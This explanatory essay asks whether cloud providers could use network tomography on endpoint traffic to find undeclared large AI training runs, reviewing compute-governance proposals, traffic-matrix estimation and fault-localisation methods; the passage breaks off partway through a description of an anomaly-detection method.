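# Network tomography for compute verification: can a cloud provider locate undeclared AI training runs from endpoint traffic alone?

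## What a cloud provider would have to infer

Network tomography is a family of statistical methods for inferring what happens inside a communication network from measurements at its edge or from totals on its links. Engineers use it when measuring every path or transfer directly would be too expensive, or when somebody else owns the network. The name comes from medical tomography, which reconstructs the inside of a body from readings taken outside it. A newer use is in regulating artificial intelligence. Training a leading AI model occupies thousands of machines for weeks or months, and those machines usually exchange data repeatedly throughout. A cloud provider that rents out the machines, or a regulator with access to the provider's measurements, might therefore be able to use the traffic at the machines' network ports to find large undeclared training runs and rank them by size.

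### Why training runs, and how to count them

The amount of computation used in training is one of the few things governments can measure when overseeing the most capable AI systems. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that new capabilities, and the risks that come with them, are likely to appear first in models trained with very large amounts of computation. Only a few organisations can afford such amounts, so a rule tied to computation would affect almost no one else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is more cautious, calling the size of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large dataset, "sometimes a proxy" for risk. This proxy becomes less reliable over time because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Heim and colleagues therefore want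 regulators to keep revising any threshold, and Scher and Thiergart think that agreements may later have to cover post-training and the running of finished models as well.

The unit of count is the operation, a single multiplication or addition. The usual abbreviation is FLOP, for floating-point operation. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip; the size of a training run is a total. For a run on N accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as GPUs), each with peak speed P, working for a time t at utilisation u (the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice), the total is

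C = N × P × t × u

Heim and colleagues apply this formula to 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, and get around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. That looks high, because an H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, which gives about 38,000 chips. In 8-bit arithmetic the peak doubles, and about 19,000 chips would be enough. An observer who knows exactly how many chips ran and for how long, but not the number format, can therefore still be wrong about the number of operations by a factor of two.

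A provider can roughly estimate each customer's total compute from its invoices, since it knows how many machines the customer rented and for how long. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. The estimate is an upper bound. The same chips over the same three months could have been used for one very large training run, a dozen small ones, or a finished model answering users' questions, and the invoice would be the same. A provider that has to enforce a rule about training needs to know which of these happened.

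### The provider as record keeper and verifier

Heim and colleagues made the first developed proposal that providers should find this out. They compare compute providers to banks. Governments rely on banks to identify customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions because they could never watch every payment themselves. Compute providers could similarly act as intermediaries between AI developers and the state by securing the models on their premises, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and cutting off customers who break the rules. The proposal also counts firms that run data centres purely for their own use as providers, so a developer could not escape the scheme by running its own data centres.

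Record keeping mostly means keeping data that providers already collect for billing and maintenance. Verification takes more work, and Heim and colleagues sketch a procedure for it. The provider lists the hardware configurations it rents out that could train a frontier model. It runs known workloads on them and uses the measurements to set thresholds or train a classifier. From then on, it identifies every customer who wants such a configuration, asks what the customer intends to run, compares the answer with the classifier's output, and reviews doubtful cases by hand.

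Their paper also gives the reason to think network data could serve here. They expect a frontier training run to have recognisable features: tens of thousands of accelerators (as of 2024), fairly constant utilisation, communication between machines in patterns that follow from how the developer has split the model across them, and little traffic with the internet. In six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024, they learned that companies often already collect measurements of this kind to tune their services. Their list of data that providers already have includes the use of network bandwidth between machines.

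US regulators and legislators have since taken up parts of the scheme, unevenly. President Trump revoked executive order 14110, which served as their case study, in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule, would make US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models. The first duty comes from an executive order of January 2021, and the second from order 14110. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry based on a March 2025 copy of the rule, lists it as proposed and not enacted. In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives introduced a Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Department of Commerce, according to *US Cloud Bill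 Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) by the news agency IANS.

A stricter measure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence when overseas data centres use advanced chips under US export control to supply significant volumes of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. Data centres must also investigate who owns their customers. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, so a customer's workload can now matter legally, as well as its identity. The rule also adds up computing power across "linked data centers" that work as one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

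Identity checks and licences do not show what the machines are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) states that nobody can verify or enforce a threshold or a reporting duty without visibility into how compute is used. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) observes that many proposals in the field rely implicitly on someone being able to tell reliably when developers are training.

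Other recent proposals start with the developer's own account. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and that third-party auditors verify the reports. He worries that a company could evade almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on machines that nobody effectively monitors. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the database behind such a report, which records each workload's type, chip type, chip-hours and model. To count as declared, an inferred training run would have to match an entry in a register like this, held by a regulator.

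### What there is to see in a data centre

The basic unit of an AI data centre is the machine, a server that holds several accelerators, often eight. Short, very fast private links connect the accelerators inside it. Each machine also has network ports, and each port is an endpoint, where traffic enters or leaves the network. Cables connect the ports to switches, which read the address on each packet of data and pass it on. Further layers of switches connect the first layer, so any machine can reach any other.

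A pod is a group of machines with fast links to one another and a measured or limited link to the outside. Scher and Thiergart discuss a deliberately restrictive version with 128 chips. Its outside link can carry the text that a finished model reads and writes, but is too narrow for gradients, the corrections to the model that machines have to exchange when they train it together. The operator runs the data centre and controls its equipment, and in a public cloud is usually the provider. A tenant is a customer who rents machines.

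A job is one program running on a group of machines that work together. A training run is all the computation that goes into training one model, and it may consist of one job or several. Within a job, training repeats a step in which the machines process a batch of data, exchange their results, and update the model. An observer of the network hopes to see this exchange. But traffic that stays on the private links never reaches a port, and in some newer designs, such as Nvidia's 72-chip racks, those links join many machines.

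How much of the rest an observer sees depends on where the measurements come from.

| View | What the observer has | What is missing | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow records from switches | Source, destination, time and size of each transfer | The content of the transfer | The operator; a regulator who obtains the operator's logs |
| Byte counts per machine | Total sent and total received at each port in each time interval | The other party to every transfer | The operator, from ordinary port counters; an auditor who receives only these totals |
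| Totals at a pod or site boundary | Total crossing the boundary in each direction | Everything that stays inside the boundary | The operator; an inspector with a meter on the boundary link |
| Internet traffic seen from outside | Volume, timing and outside addresses of the site's internet traffic | Everything inside the site, and whatever leaves it on private lines | The telecoms carriers that serve the site; an intelligence agency |

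Complete flow records give an observer far more information than byte counts do. A traffic matrix is the table of how much each endpoint sends to each other endpoint. For 1,000 endpoints it has 999,000 entries, excluding traffic from an endpoint to itself. Complete flow records fill in the whole table, so the observer only has to work out what the traffic means. Byte counts supply 2,000 numbers per interval, a sent total and a received total for each endpoint. The observer must then first solve the classical problem of network tomography, inferring which of the many tables compatible with those totals was the real one.

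Heim and colleagues rate the fuller view highly because the source, destination and timing of transfers can reveal how machines cooperate on one workload. Communication between two machines is a sign that they belong to the same workload, even when the workload is unknown. They see a narrower use for boundary totals. Providers already meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and sometimes bill for it, and these figures can help establish whether machines elsewhere took part in a run. The view from outside is the only one that needs no help from the operator, but it is also the least informative, since a training run that exchanges little data with the internet looks much like idle machines from there.

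### The question and its premises

To locate an unauthorised training run from endpoint traffic alone, a cloud provider would have to identify the machines carrying it out. Detecting that a large run is under way somewhere on a site is a weaker result, though it might still be useful to a regulator.

"Unauthorised" has to mean "undeclared", because few rules require anyone to get permission before training a model. The laws of California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on frontier AI in the US Congress. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer releases a model, after training is over. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to regulating training, since a federal body could require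 companies to set and keep to limits on the inputs to development. The export rule of November 2026 does require permission in advance, but for supplying large volumes of compute to companies from certain countries, not for starting a training run. An undeclared run is a training run above a reporting threshold that matches no entry in the register of declared runs.

Relying on endpoint traffic alone rules out power readings, data from the chips and billing records. This makes the task harder than the one Heim and colleagues had in mind, because they hold that many single measurements give limited insight and recommend combining them. The restriction is artificial for a provider, which always knows which tenant rents which machine. It is less artificial for an outside inspector, who may have only a network tap, and it is the only way to learn how much can be inferred from the traffic itself.

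The machines are also known to exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips in use for several months, into two tasks: accounting for the use of known data centres, and making sure that nobody has hidden ones. Endpoint traffic is relevant only to the first task, because it cannot reveal a data centre where nobody measures traffic.

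The argument for "yes" then runs as follows.

1. **Training traffic is distinctive.** Large training runs produce traffic that differs from the traffic of other workloads, including finished models that serve users.
2. **It shows at the endpoints.** The difference survives in what the observer records. It does not stay on private links inside the machines or vanish into a total taken over too long an interval.
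3. **The observer can assign it to a group of machines.** The outcome is a list that puts, say, these 400 machines in one job and their neighbours in another.
4. **The observer can estimate the group's compute.** Traffic gives the number of machines and the duration, and the observer has some defensible way of supplying chip speed and utilisation.
5. **The observer can check the result against declarations with few false alarms.** Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.
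6. **The measurements are honest.** Nobody with a reason to hide a run has altered the counters or the logs.

If all six premises hold, the provider can identify the machines behind undeclared runs and rank the runs by size. Weaker conclusions need fewer premises. Locating a run requires the first three and the sixth. Ranking runs also requires a weak form of the fourth, since a provider that overestimates every run by half still gets the order right, although the same error would put some runs on the wrong side of a legal threshold. The third premise depends heavily on the provider's view of the traffic, because a boundary total can at best show which pod a run is in, not which machines it uses.

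Disguise can defeat the argument in two ways. A tenant can pad its traffic with meaningless data, which undermines the first premise even though the traffic records remain accurate. An operator can edit the records, which undermines the sixth. A provider checking on a tenant reads its own switches, so padding is its main concern. When a regulator checks on a provider that trains its own models, the provider owns the switches and could edit the records.

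## How network tomography recovers hidden traffic from totals

Network tomography starts from a system of linear equations, usually written as

y = Ax

Here y is the list of measurements, x is the list of unknown quantities, and A is a table of zeros and ones showing which unknowns add up to which measurement. In a communication network, one measurement might be the number of bytes that crossed a certain cable in five minutes. The unknowns are then the flows, which are the entries of the traffic matrix for those five minutes. An entry of A is 1 if the flow's route includes the cable and 0 otherwise. Engineers call A the routing matrix and can normally work it out from the settings of the network's equipment.

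Vardi posed the problem for computer networks and named the field in *Network Tomography* (1996). In 1937, Kruithof had already published a way to estimate telephone traffic from incoming and outgoing totals. *Traffic Matrix Estimation on a Large IP Backbone*, by Gunnar, Johansson and Telkamp, discusses his method as a candidate for estimating internet traffic.

### Passive and active tomography

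Two different problems share the equation. Lawrence, Michailidis and colleagues (2005) call them passive and active tomography in their review, *Network Tomography*. In passive tomography, an operator uses the counters on its own equipment to estimate the flows between endpoints. In active tomography, someone without access to the inside of a network sends test packets across it and measures how long they take or how many get lost, to estimate how each link performs.

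*Network Tomography* (Chen, Cao and Bu, 2018) gives a small example of active tomography. A test packet travels from a source to a branching point, which copies it to two receivers. If X₁ is the delay on the shared link and X₂ and X₃ are the delays on the two branches, the receivers measure Y₁ = X₁ + X₂ and Y₂ = X₁ + X₃. There are only two measurements for three unknowns, but a delay on the shared link raises both measurements, so the observer can learn about that link from how closely they rise and fall together. Boolean tomography, a simplified version, infers only whether each link is working.

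Compute verification resembles passive tomography because a cloud provider already knows how its links perform but lacks a record of which machines exchange data. Byte counts per machine are the least informative case, since they give only totals at the edge of the network and no measurements from the links inside it. *Traffic Rate Network Tomography with Higher-Order Cumulants* (Lev-Ari, Ephraim and Mark, 2020) reports that Vanderbei and Iannone studied this case at about the same time as Vardi.

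### Four machines, twelve flows, seven equations

Suppose four machines each send 1 GB and receive 1 GB in some interval. At least three traffic patterns would produce these totals.

| Sender | Two pairs | One ring | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 1 GB to machine 2 | 1 GB to machine 2 | ⅓ GB to each of the others |
| Machine 2 | 1 GB to machine 1 | 1 GB to machine 3 | ⅓ GB to each of the others |
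| Machine 3 | 1 GB to machine 4 | 1 GB to machine 4 | ⅓ GB to each of the others |
| Machine 4 | 1 GB to machine 3 | 1 GB to machine 1 | ⅓ GB to each of the others |

Each machine can send to three others, so there are 12 unknown flows. Every byte that one machine sends, another receives, so any seven of the eight totals determine the last one. That leaves seven independent equations for 12 unknowns, so the observer could choose values for five flows, within limits, and calculate the rest.

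Two pairs suggest two jobs on two machines each, while a ring suggests one job on four. If a rule required customers to report any job on more than three machines, the same eight totals would fit both a customer who had to report and one who did not. Other tables fit the totals too. There are nine in which every machine sends its whole gigabyte to a single other machine, three pairings and six rings, and any weighted average of the nine also fits.

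A site with n endpoints, where n is at least three, has n(n−1) unknown flows and 2n−1 independent equations. With 1,000 endpoints, there are about 500 unknowns for every equation. The problem gets worse as the site gets larger, because the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of endpoints while the number of equations grows only linearly.

A flow cannot be larger than the total its sender sent or the total its receiver received, so a machine that sent and received nothing had no flows. The flows among the other machines are generally not identifiable, meaning that more than one set of values fits the totals. To get a single answer, an observer has to add an assumption about the traffic or find more data.

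### Starting from a guess: gravity and entropy

The simplest assumption is the gravity model. It takes its name from Newton's law, in which the pull between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses. Here the flow from i to j is proportional to the product of what i sends and what j receives:

xᵢⱼ ≈ sᵢ × rⱼ / T

where sᵢ is the total that endpoint i sends, rⱼ is the total that endpoint j receives, and T is all the traffic in the network. If endpoint j receives 10% of all traffic, the model gives it 10% of everybody's traffic. In statistical terms, source and destination are independent, so knowing where a byte came from is no help in guessing where it is going.

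Zhang, Roughan and colleagues (2004), in *Estimating Point-to-Point and Point-to-Multipoint Traffic Matrices*, use the gravity model as a starting point and correct it with the counts from links inside the network. They look for the traffic matrix, without negative entries, that minimises

‖y − Ax‖² + λ² Σₖ (xₖ/T) log(xₖ/gₖ)

where k runs over all pairs of endpoints and gₖ is the gravity estimate for pair k. The term on the left measures how badly a candidate matrix misses the link counts. The term on the right, a relative entropy, measures how far the candidate is from the gravity model. The number λ sets how much weight the gravity model gets. The solution therefore departs from gravity only as far as the link counts require. Their version also includes a fact about internet carriers: such a carrier rarely passes traffic from one neighbouring carrier straight to another, so they set those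 flows to zero.

They tested the method on 506 hourly data sets from AT&T's North American backbone, which cover most of June 2002. To check the method's estimates, they built each traffic matrix from flow records covering about 80% of the traffic and then calculated the link counts it would produce. The mean error was 11.3%, and more than 80% of the flows had errors below 20%. When they added random errors with a standard deviation of 10% to the link counts, the mean error rose to 18%.

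These results are good for capacity planning but less impressive for finding out who communicates with whom, because the error percentages are relative to the average flow size. If a method completely missed a flow a tenth of that size, the error would be 10%.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the network's layout. Zhang and colleagues tried the method on two artificial networks of 20 locations. In one, every two locations had a direct link, so the link counts were the flows and the error almost vanished. The other was a star, with one link from each location to a central hub. Its link counts gave only the totals entering and leaving each location, and the estimates were the least accurate of all. A verifier with only byte counts per machine has the same kind of information as in the star, so it can make almost no correction to the gravity model.

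In the four-machine example, once the observer rules out machines sending to themselves, the gravity model gives the even spread whether the real traffic ran in two pairs or in a ring. Minimising the entropy term changes nothing, because the even spread already fits the totals. Zhang and colleagues found that on AT&T's backbone, knowing a packet's source gives about 0.1 bits of information about its destination. In both the pairs and the ring, the source determines the destination completely, which gives 2 bits, the maximum for four machines. The gravity model suits a backbone because each large link carries the mixed traffic of very many customers. There is almost none of this mixing when machines talk only to other members of their own job.

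Medina, Taft and colleagues (2002), in *Traffic Matrix Estimation*, examined how much the estimates depend on the starting guess. They compared three earlier methods on a 14-node model of a carrier's backbone. Nobody had a complete real traffic matrix to test against, so they generated five kinds of artificial traffic. Each range below covers the results for all five kinds.

| Method | Assumed distribution of each flow | Average error, good starting guess | Average error, poorer starting guess |
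|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | None | 170–208% (uses no guess) | – |
| Bayesian estimation | Poisson | 20–41% | 37–63% |
| Maximum likelihood | Gaussian | 11–22% | 22–39% |

The good guess was the true matrix with some random noise added, which is more information than a real operator would have. Adding more noise nearly doubled the maximum-likelihood method's errors. Both statistical methods did worst when a minority of pairs exchanged far more traffic than the rest, because they pull their estimates towards a middle value that few of the real flows have.

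A smaller test in the same paper has the dimensions of the example above, with 12 flows and seven link counts. Linear programming set five of the flows to zero and was wrong by 98% on average, against 13% for the Bayesian method. But the true flows all lay between 267 and 324, so guessing 295 for every flow would have been off by only about 4%. A method can therefore score well on such traffic without being able to distinguish pairs of machines that communicate from pairs that do not.

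### What repeated measurements add

Counters keep running, and an observer who reads them every few seconds or minutes can see which totals rise and fall together. This opens up a different kind of solution. It needs the assumption that the flows are statistically independent of one another, so that an increase in one makes an increase in another neither more nor less likely. (The gravity model concerns something else, the source and destination of a single byte.) The covariance of two quantities measures how much they vary together, and a quantity's covariance with itself is its variance. For two different machines i and j,

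sᵢ = Σₖ xᵢₖ and rⱼ = Σₗ xₗⱼ

Cov(sᵢ, rⱼ) = Σₖ Σₗ Cov(xᵢₖ, xₗⱼ) = Var(xᵢⱼ)

In the first line, a machine's sent total is the sum of its outgoing flows, and its received total is the sum of its incoming flows. In the second line, the covariance of any two different flows is zero because the flows are independent. Only the flow from i to j appears in both sums, so the covariance of i's sent total and j's received total equals the variance of that flow.

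This separates the pairs from the ring. If the flows in the example fluctuate around 1 GB, the amount machine 2 sends varies with the amount machine 1 receives when the machines work in pairs, and with the amount machine 3 receives when they form a ring. There are n(n−1) such covariances, one for each unknown flow. Vardi's general condition, as Lev-Ari and colleagues state it, is that every flow crosses at least one measured link and no two flows cross the same set of measured links. Totals at the endpoints always meet this condition, because no two flows have both the same sender and the same receiver.

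A flow that never changes has zero variance, so a method that relies on variance cannot detect it. If the four machines sent exactly 1 GB in every interval, a year of measurements would give no more information than the first reading.

Estimating a covariance also takes many intervals. If a machine exchanges flows of equal variance v with m others, its sent total has variance mv, as does the received total of a similar machine. Over N intervals, chance alone produces an apparent covariance of around mv/√N between the two totals, while the true value for one flow is v. N must be about m² just for the true value to equal the noise. For a machine with 100 partners, that means 10,000 intervals, which take five weeks at one reading every five minutes or just under three hours at one per second.

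Chen and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, if flows are independent, their totals determine the distribution of every flow except for a shift. The observer can learn how much each flow varies and the shape of that variation, but not its average, because adding a constant to some flows and subtracting it from others can leave every total unchanged. The variance may be enough to show which machines communicate, but estimating how much they send requires a rule linking the average to the variance.

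Vardi took the rule from the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a steady average rate. Its variance equals its mean, so if packets arrive in this way, the covariance above is the average flow itself. Cao and colleagues loosened the rule in *Time-Varying Network Tomography* (2000). They assumed that each flow follows a normal distribution whose variance is a constant times a power of its mean:

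Var(xᵢⱼ) = φ × (mean of xᵢⱼ)ᶜ

They found that an exponent c of 2, which makes a flow's typical fluctuation proportional to its size, fitted data from a local network well. They also refitted the model over a moving window so that the averages could change during the day, and proved that the model is identifiable from the counts that routers collect.

Medina and colleagues checked these rules against packets recorded at three sites of a large carrier and found they held for some routes in some hours. One of their measures was kurtosis, defined so that it is zero for a normal distribution and grows as extreme values become more common. On one route it was 0.85, 8.5, 37 and 44 in four different hours, while on another it never rose above 1.5. The power law between mean and variance fit better, but the exponent differed from route to route, and the method needs a single exponent for all flows.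 The researchers had no data to test independence. The method relies on that assumption most, and synchronised training traffic violates it.

Repeated readings helped little in their comparison. Giving the maximum-likelihood method ten intervals instead of one changed the average error by one to four percentage points, and for one kind of traffic the error increased. A longer window gave similar results. Too few readings may be part of the reason, since the m² rule requires roughly 170 intervals when each node has 13 partners. Lev-Ari and colleagues got more information from each reading by also using third-order statistics, which capture how lopsided the fluctuations are. On a model of NSFnet, an early US research network, this reduced the mean squared error by about 12% to 18% relative to the theoretical minimum of Vardi's method.

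Even a perfect result here would give only average traffic. Each interval still has just 2n−1 equations, so an observer can know the long-run average between two machines without knowing how much traffic passed between them in a particular interval.

Backbone operators can also change routes on purpose, as Lawrence and colleagues describe, so that the same flows cross different links and the counters produce new equations. Rerouting adds no information to byte counts per machine, because the totals at the endpoints are the same whichever route the data takes. It is more useful for each switch to count the traffic between each pair of incoming and outgoing ports. In the AT&T data, these counts reduced the mean error from 11.3% to 3.1%. In a star network, the hub's table of these counts is the traffic matrix.

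### Assuming that most machines never talk

In a data centre, most pairs of machines exchange nothing, so an observer might prefer the traffic matrix with the fewest flows that fits the totals. This can work when the totals are distinctive. If one machine sends 3 GB and another sends 5 GB, while a third receives 3 GB and a fourth receives 5 GB, the sparsest matrix has the first machine sending only to the third and the second only to the fourth.

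Choosing the solution with the fewest flows fails for the four identical machines. Each has to send to at least one other, so no solution has fewer than four flows, and all three pairings and all six rings have exactly four. Searching for the solution with the fewest non-zero entries is also slow, so statisticians usually minimise the sum of the entries instead, which tends to give a sparse answer. But when the observer has every machine's sent total, every matrix that fits the totals has the same sum, so minimising it rules out none of them.

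The older methods have done poorly in data centres. In *The Nature of Data Center Traffic*, Kandula, Sengupta and colleagues (2009) logged the traffic of a 1,500-server cluster for two months and asked whether tomography from simple counters could have replaced the logs. *ATME*, by Hu, Qiao and Luo, reports that it could not and gives two reasons. First, traffic between racks is sparse, which contradicts the gravity model. In one data centre with 75 racks, each rack exchanged substantial traffic with no more than ten others. Second, data centres have many alternative routes between the same two racks. Even a small design with eight racks has more than 100 possible routes and only 24 link counts.

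Their own method uses the provider's rental records to make a sparse first guess at the traffic. Machines rented by different customers rarely communicate, so the guess assumes that all traffic stays between machines of the same customer. The method then ignores links that are almost unused, which reduces the number of possible routes, and looks for the traffic matrix that best fits both the guess and the counts on the remaining links. In a small test data centre and in larger simulations, it was faster and more accurate than two existing methods.

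A cloud provider has these records. If it knows that machines 1 and 2 belong to one customer and machines 3 and 4 to another, only four of the 12 flows are possible, and the totals fix each of them at 1 GB. But the provider has then inferred the boundary between the jobs from its customer list, not from the traffic. The list does not help when one customer rents all four machines, which is when a provider would most want to know whether it is looking at one large job or two small ones.

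### What learned methods assume

The accuracy of each solution depends on how closely real traffic fits its assumption, and the choice of assumption can matter more than the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues note that the same is true in seismology, astronomy and medical imaging, where researchers also have more unknowns than data and their reconstructions are only as good as the side information they use.

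Recent methods learn part of that side information from examples. Hu, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *Network Tomography with Path-Centric Graph Neural Network*, train a neural network to do active tomography with an incomplete map of the network. The model learns from measured pairs of endpoints and predicts delay or capacity for the others. It did better than earlier methods on real and synthetic networks. The method assumes that data takes the best-performing route, that the network is connected but has relatively few links, and that the best route between two points is never worse than a detour through a third.

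Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *PLATONT*, train one model on several tomography problems at once, including traffic estimation. Their main assumption is that delay, packet loss and bandwidth all reflect a single hidden state of the network, so data on one helps estimate the others. They state that traffic estimation also needs further structure, such as flows that change smoothly over time, a traffic matrix built from a few recurring patterns, or sparsity. Road traffic estimation uses the same equation and also needs added structure. *Linearly Constrained Generalized Linear Models with Applications in Origin-Destination Estimation* (2026) notes that modellers commonly allow only a few representative routes between any two zones of a city.

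A neural network trained on a provider's past traffic would assume that new traffic resembles the old, which is harder to inspect. The eight totals from the four machines are the same for the pairs and for the ring, so the model could not tell them apart from those totals alone. If most earlier jobs on those machines had used all four, it would report a single four-machine job, and it would be wrong whenever a customer used the machines differently.

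## How faults and anomalies are located from end-to-end measurements

Network operators usually don't need to estimate every flow. When something breaks, they need to detect that there is a fault, locate the link, switch or flow responsible, and rank the possible causes to decide what to repair first. A ranking can be useful even when no single cause is certain. A cloud provider looking for training runs faces the same three tasks, and a ranking would show it which groups of machines to investigate first.

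### Boolean tomography and where monitors must stand

Boolean tomography uses the crudest possible measurement, whether a test packet gets through. A path fails if at least one element on it fails. With 1 for "failed" and 0 for "working",

cᵢ = maxⱼ (Rᵢⱼ × wⱼ)

where wⱼ is the unknown state of node j, Rᵢⱼ is 1 if path i crosses node j and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is the observed state of path i. This is y = Ax with the sum replaced by a maximum, so two failures on a path look the same as one.

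Ma, He and colleagues (2015), in *Network Capability in Localizing Node Failures via End-to-end Path Measurements*, give an example with three monitors, m₁ to m₃, which send and receive test packets, and four other nodes, v₁ to v₄, which can fail. The network's routing allows three test paths:

- Path 1: m₁ – v₁ – m₂
- Path 2: m₂ – v₄ – m₃
- Path 3: m₁ – v₂ – v₄ – m₃

| Failed nodes | Failing paths |
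|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 |
| v₂ | 3 |
| v₄ | 2 and 3 |
| v₂ and v₄ | 2 and 3 |
| v₃ | None |

If exactly one of v₁, v₂ and v₄ has failed, the failing paths identify the failed node. But if v₄ has failed, path 3 fails whether or not v₂ is working, so the monitors cannot determine whether v₂ has failed too. They cannot detect a failure of v₃ because no test path crosses it.

When a single element has failed, the suspects are the elements that lie on every failing path and on no working path. *Adaptive E2E Monitoring Path Selection with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Choudhury, Bojinov and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to links in optical networks. For example, if only path 3 fails, v₂ and v₄ are both on it, but v₄ is also on path 2, which still works, so v₄ is ruled out and v₂ remains a suspect. The rule is unreliable when more than one element fails. If v₁ and v₂ both fail, paths 1 and 3 fail,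 but they have no node in common, so the list of suspects is empty. Choudhury and colleagues train a model to choose the test paths in two rounds, first spreading them over the whole network and then concentrating them around the suspects. In simulations, the model's first-round choices were close to optimal.

Ma and colleagues call a set of nodes S k-identifiable if, for any two possible sets of failed nodes that have at most k members each and differ within S, some test path crosses exactly one of them. If at most k nodes fail anywhere in the network, the test paths can then show which nodes in S have failed. In the example, {v₁, v₂, v₄} is 1-identifiable but not 2-identifiable, because no test path distinguishes a failure of v₄ alone from a failure of both v₂ and v₄.

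The monitors can locate more failures when they have more control over the routes. If they can choose any route between two monitors that does not repeat a node, they gain three more test paths and can locate any three failures among all four nodes. They still cannot determine the state of v₂ when v₁, v₃ and v₄ have all failed, because every path through v₂ also passes through at least one of those nodes. If m₁ can also send a packet to v₂ and straight back, the monitors can test each node separately and locate any combination of failures.

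In general, a monitor can determine a node's state only if some test path reaches that node without crossing another node that has failed.

| Control over test routes | Condition for S to be k-identifiable |
|---|---|
| Any route, including out and back | After the loss of any k − 1 non-monitors, every remaining node in S can still reach a monitor. This is necessary and sufficient. |
| Any route between two monitors that repeats no node | After the loss of any k nodes, at most one of them a monitor, every remaining node in S can still reach a monitor. This is necessary; the same condition with k + 1 is sufficient. |
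| Fixed by the network | Each node in S has a test path to itself, or at least k other nodes would have to fail to break all the paths through it. This is necessary; the same condition with k + 1 is sufficient. |

For a single failure, the test is that each node in S must lie on at least one path, and no other node may lie on exactly the same paths. With more failures and fixed routes, checking the condition exactly takes too long on large networks, so Ma and colleagues use an approximation.

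Ma, Zhang and Srivatsa (2020), in *Neural Network Tomography*, argue that assumptions such as a known network map and a limited number of faults have kept most of this work theoretical. A data centre operator is better placed than most because it has the map and can turn any machine into a monitor. The assumption of fixed routes is more of a problem, because data centres spread traffic over many routes. Barnes and Hole (2021), in *Node Failure Localisation Problem for Load Balancing Dynamic Networks*, simulated a network in which packets avoid busy nodes and faulty nodes are slow instead of dead. Because paths in such a network don't simply work or fail, they compared the spread of delays between monitors with the spread that each candidate set of slow nodes would produce. A rule for placing monitors that Ma and co-authors had designed for fixed routes still did significantly better than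 a simpler version.

### Ranking links by votes

Large data centres rarely have just one fault. *007* (Arzani, Ciraci and colleagues, 2018) reports that, according to Microsoft's engineers, a network of more than a million links probably has more than ten bad ones at any time. The engineers cannot repair them all at once and wanted to know which ones hurt customers most. Network trouble caused 17% of customers' virtual machine reboots, and in over 70% of those cases none of the existing tools could find the link responsible.

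An obvious approach is to look for the smallest set of bad links that explains every lost packet, but this search is impractical in a network of that size. 007 replaces it with a tally:

1. A program on each machine notices when a connection has to resend a packet.
2. It sends test packets along the connection's route to find out which links are on it.
3. If the route has h links, each of them gets 1/h of a vote, since each is equally likely to have lost the packet.
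4. Every 30 seconds, a central program adds up the votes and ranks the links.

Suppose machines A and B connect to rack switch R1, C and D to R2, and E to R3, and that two upper switches, U1 and U2, join the racks. The link between R1 and U1 is faulty and drops packets from three connections. A fourth connection, from D to E, loses a packet by chance. Each connection's route has four links, so each of those links gets a quarter of that connection's vote.

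| Connection | Links on its route |
|---|---|
| A to C | A–R1, R1–U1, U1–R2, R2–C |
| B to E | B–R1, R1–U1, U1–R3, R3–E |
| B to C | B–R1, R1–U1, U1–R2, R2–C |
| D to E | D–R2, R2–U2, U2–R3, R3–E |

The faulty link, R1–U1, ranks first with ¾ of a vote. Four links have ½ (B–R1, U1–R2, R2–C and R3–E), and the other five have ¼. The rule for single failures would not have identified any link here, because no link is on all four routes. The tally is less reliable for individual connections. 007 attributes each loss to the highest-ranked link on the connection's route, so it would attribute the loss between D and E to R3–E, although any of the four links on that route could have caused it.

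To find all the bad links, 007 picks the link with the most votes, discounts the votes that this link probably caused elsewhere, and repeats the process until every link has less than 1% of the total. Discounting reduced false positives by 5%.

Voting works because a bad link usually affects several connections. In Arzani and colleagues' data, at least three connections had losses in 95% of the 30-second periods when a data centre lost at least ten packets. They proved that in a layered network like Microsoft's, the ranking very probably puts the bad links first if there are not too many of them and healthy links lose packets rarely enough. On a test cluster, 007 named the right link for 90.47% of the connections considered. During two months in a working data centre, it found every problem the older tools found, and the sources of others they had missed.

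### Finding unusual traffic in link totals

Some events, such as an attack that floods a website, leave every path working and show up only in the amount of traffic. *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004) looks for them in the byte counts of a network's links. Its five-step subspace method relies on the fact that traffic on most links follows the same few daily and weekly patterns.

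1. **Collect the readings.** A table Y has one row for each ten-minute interval of a week (1,008 rows) and one column for each link. The operator subtracts each link's average from its column.
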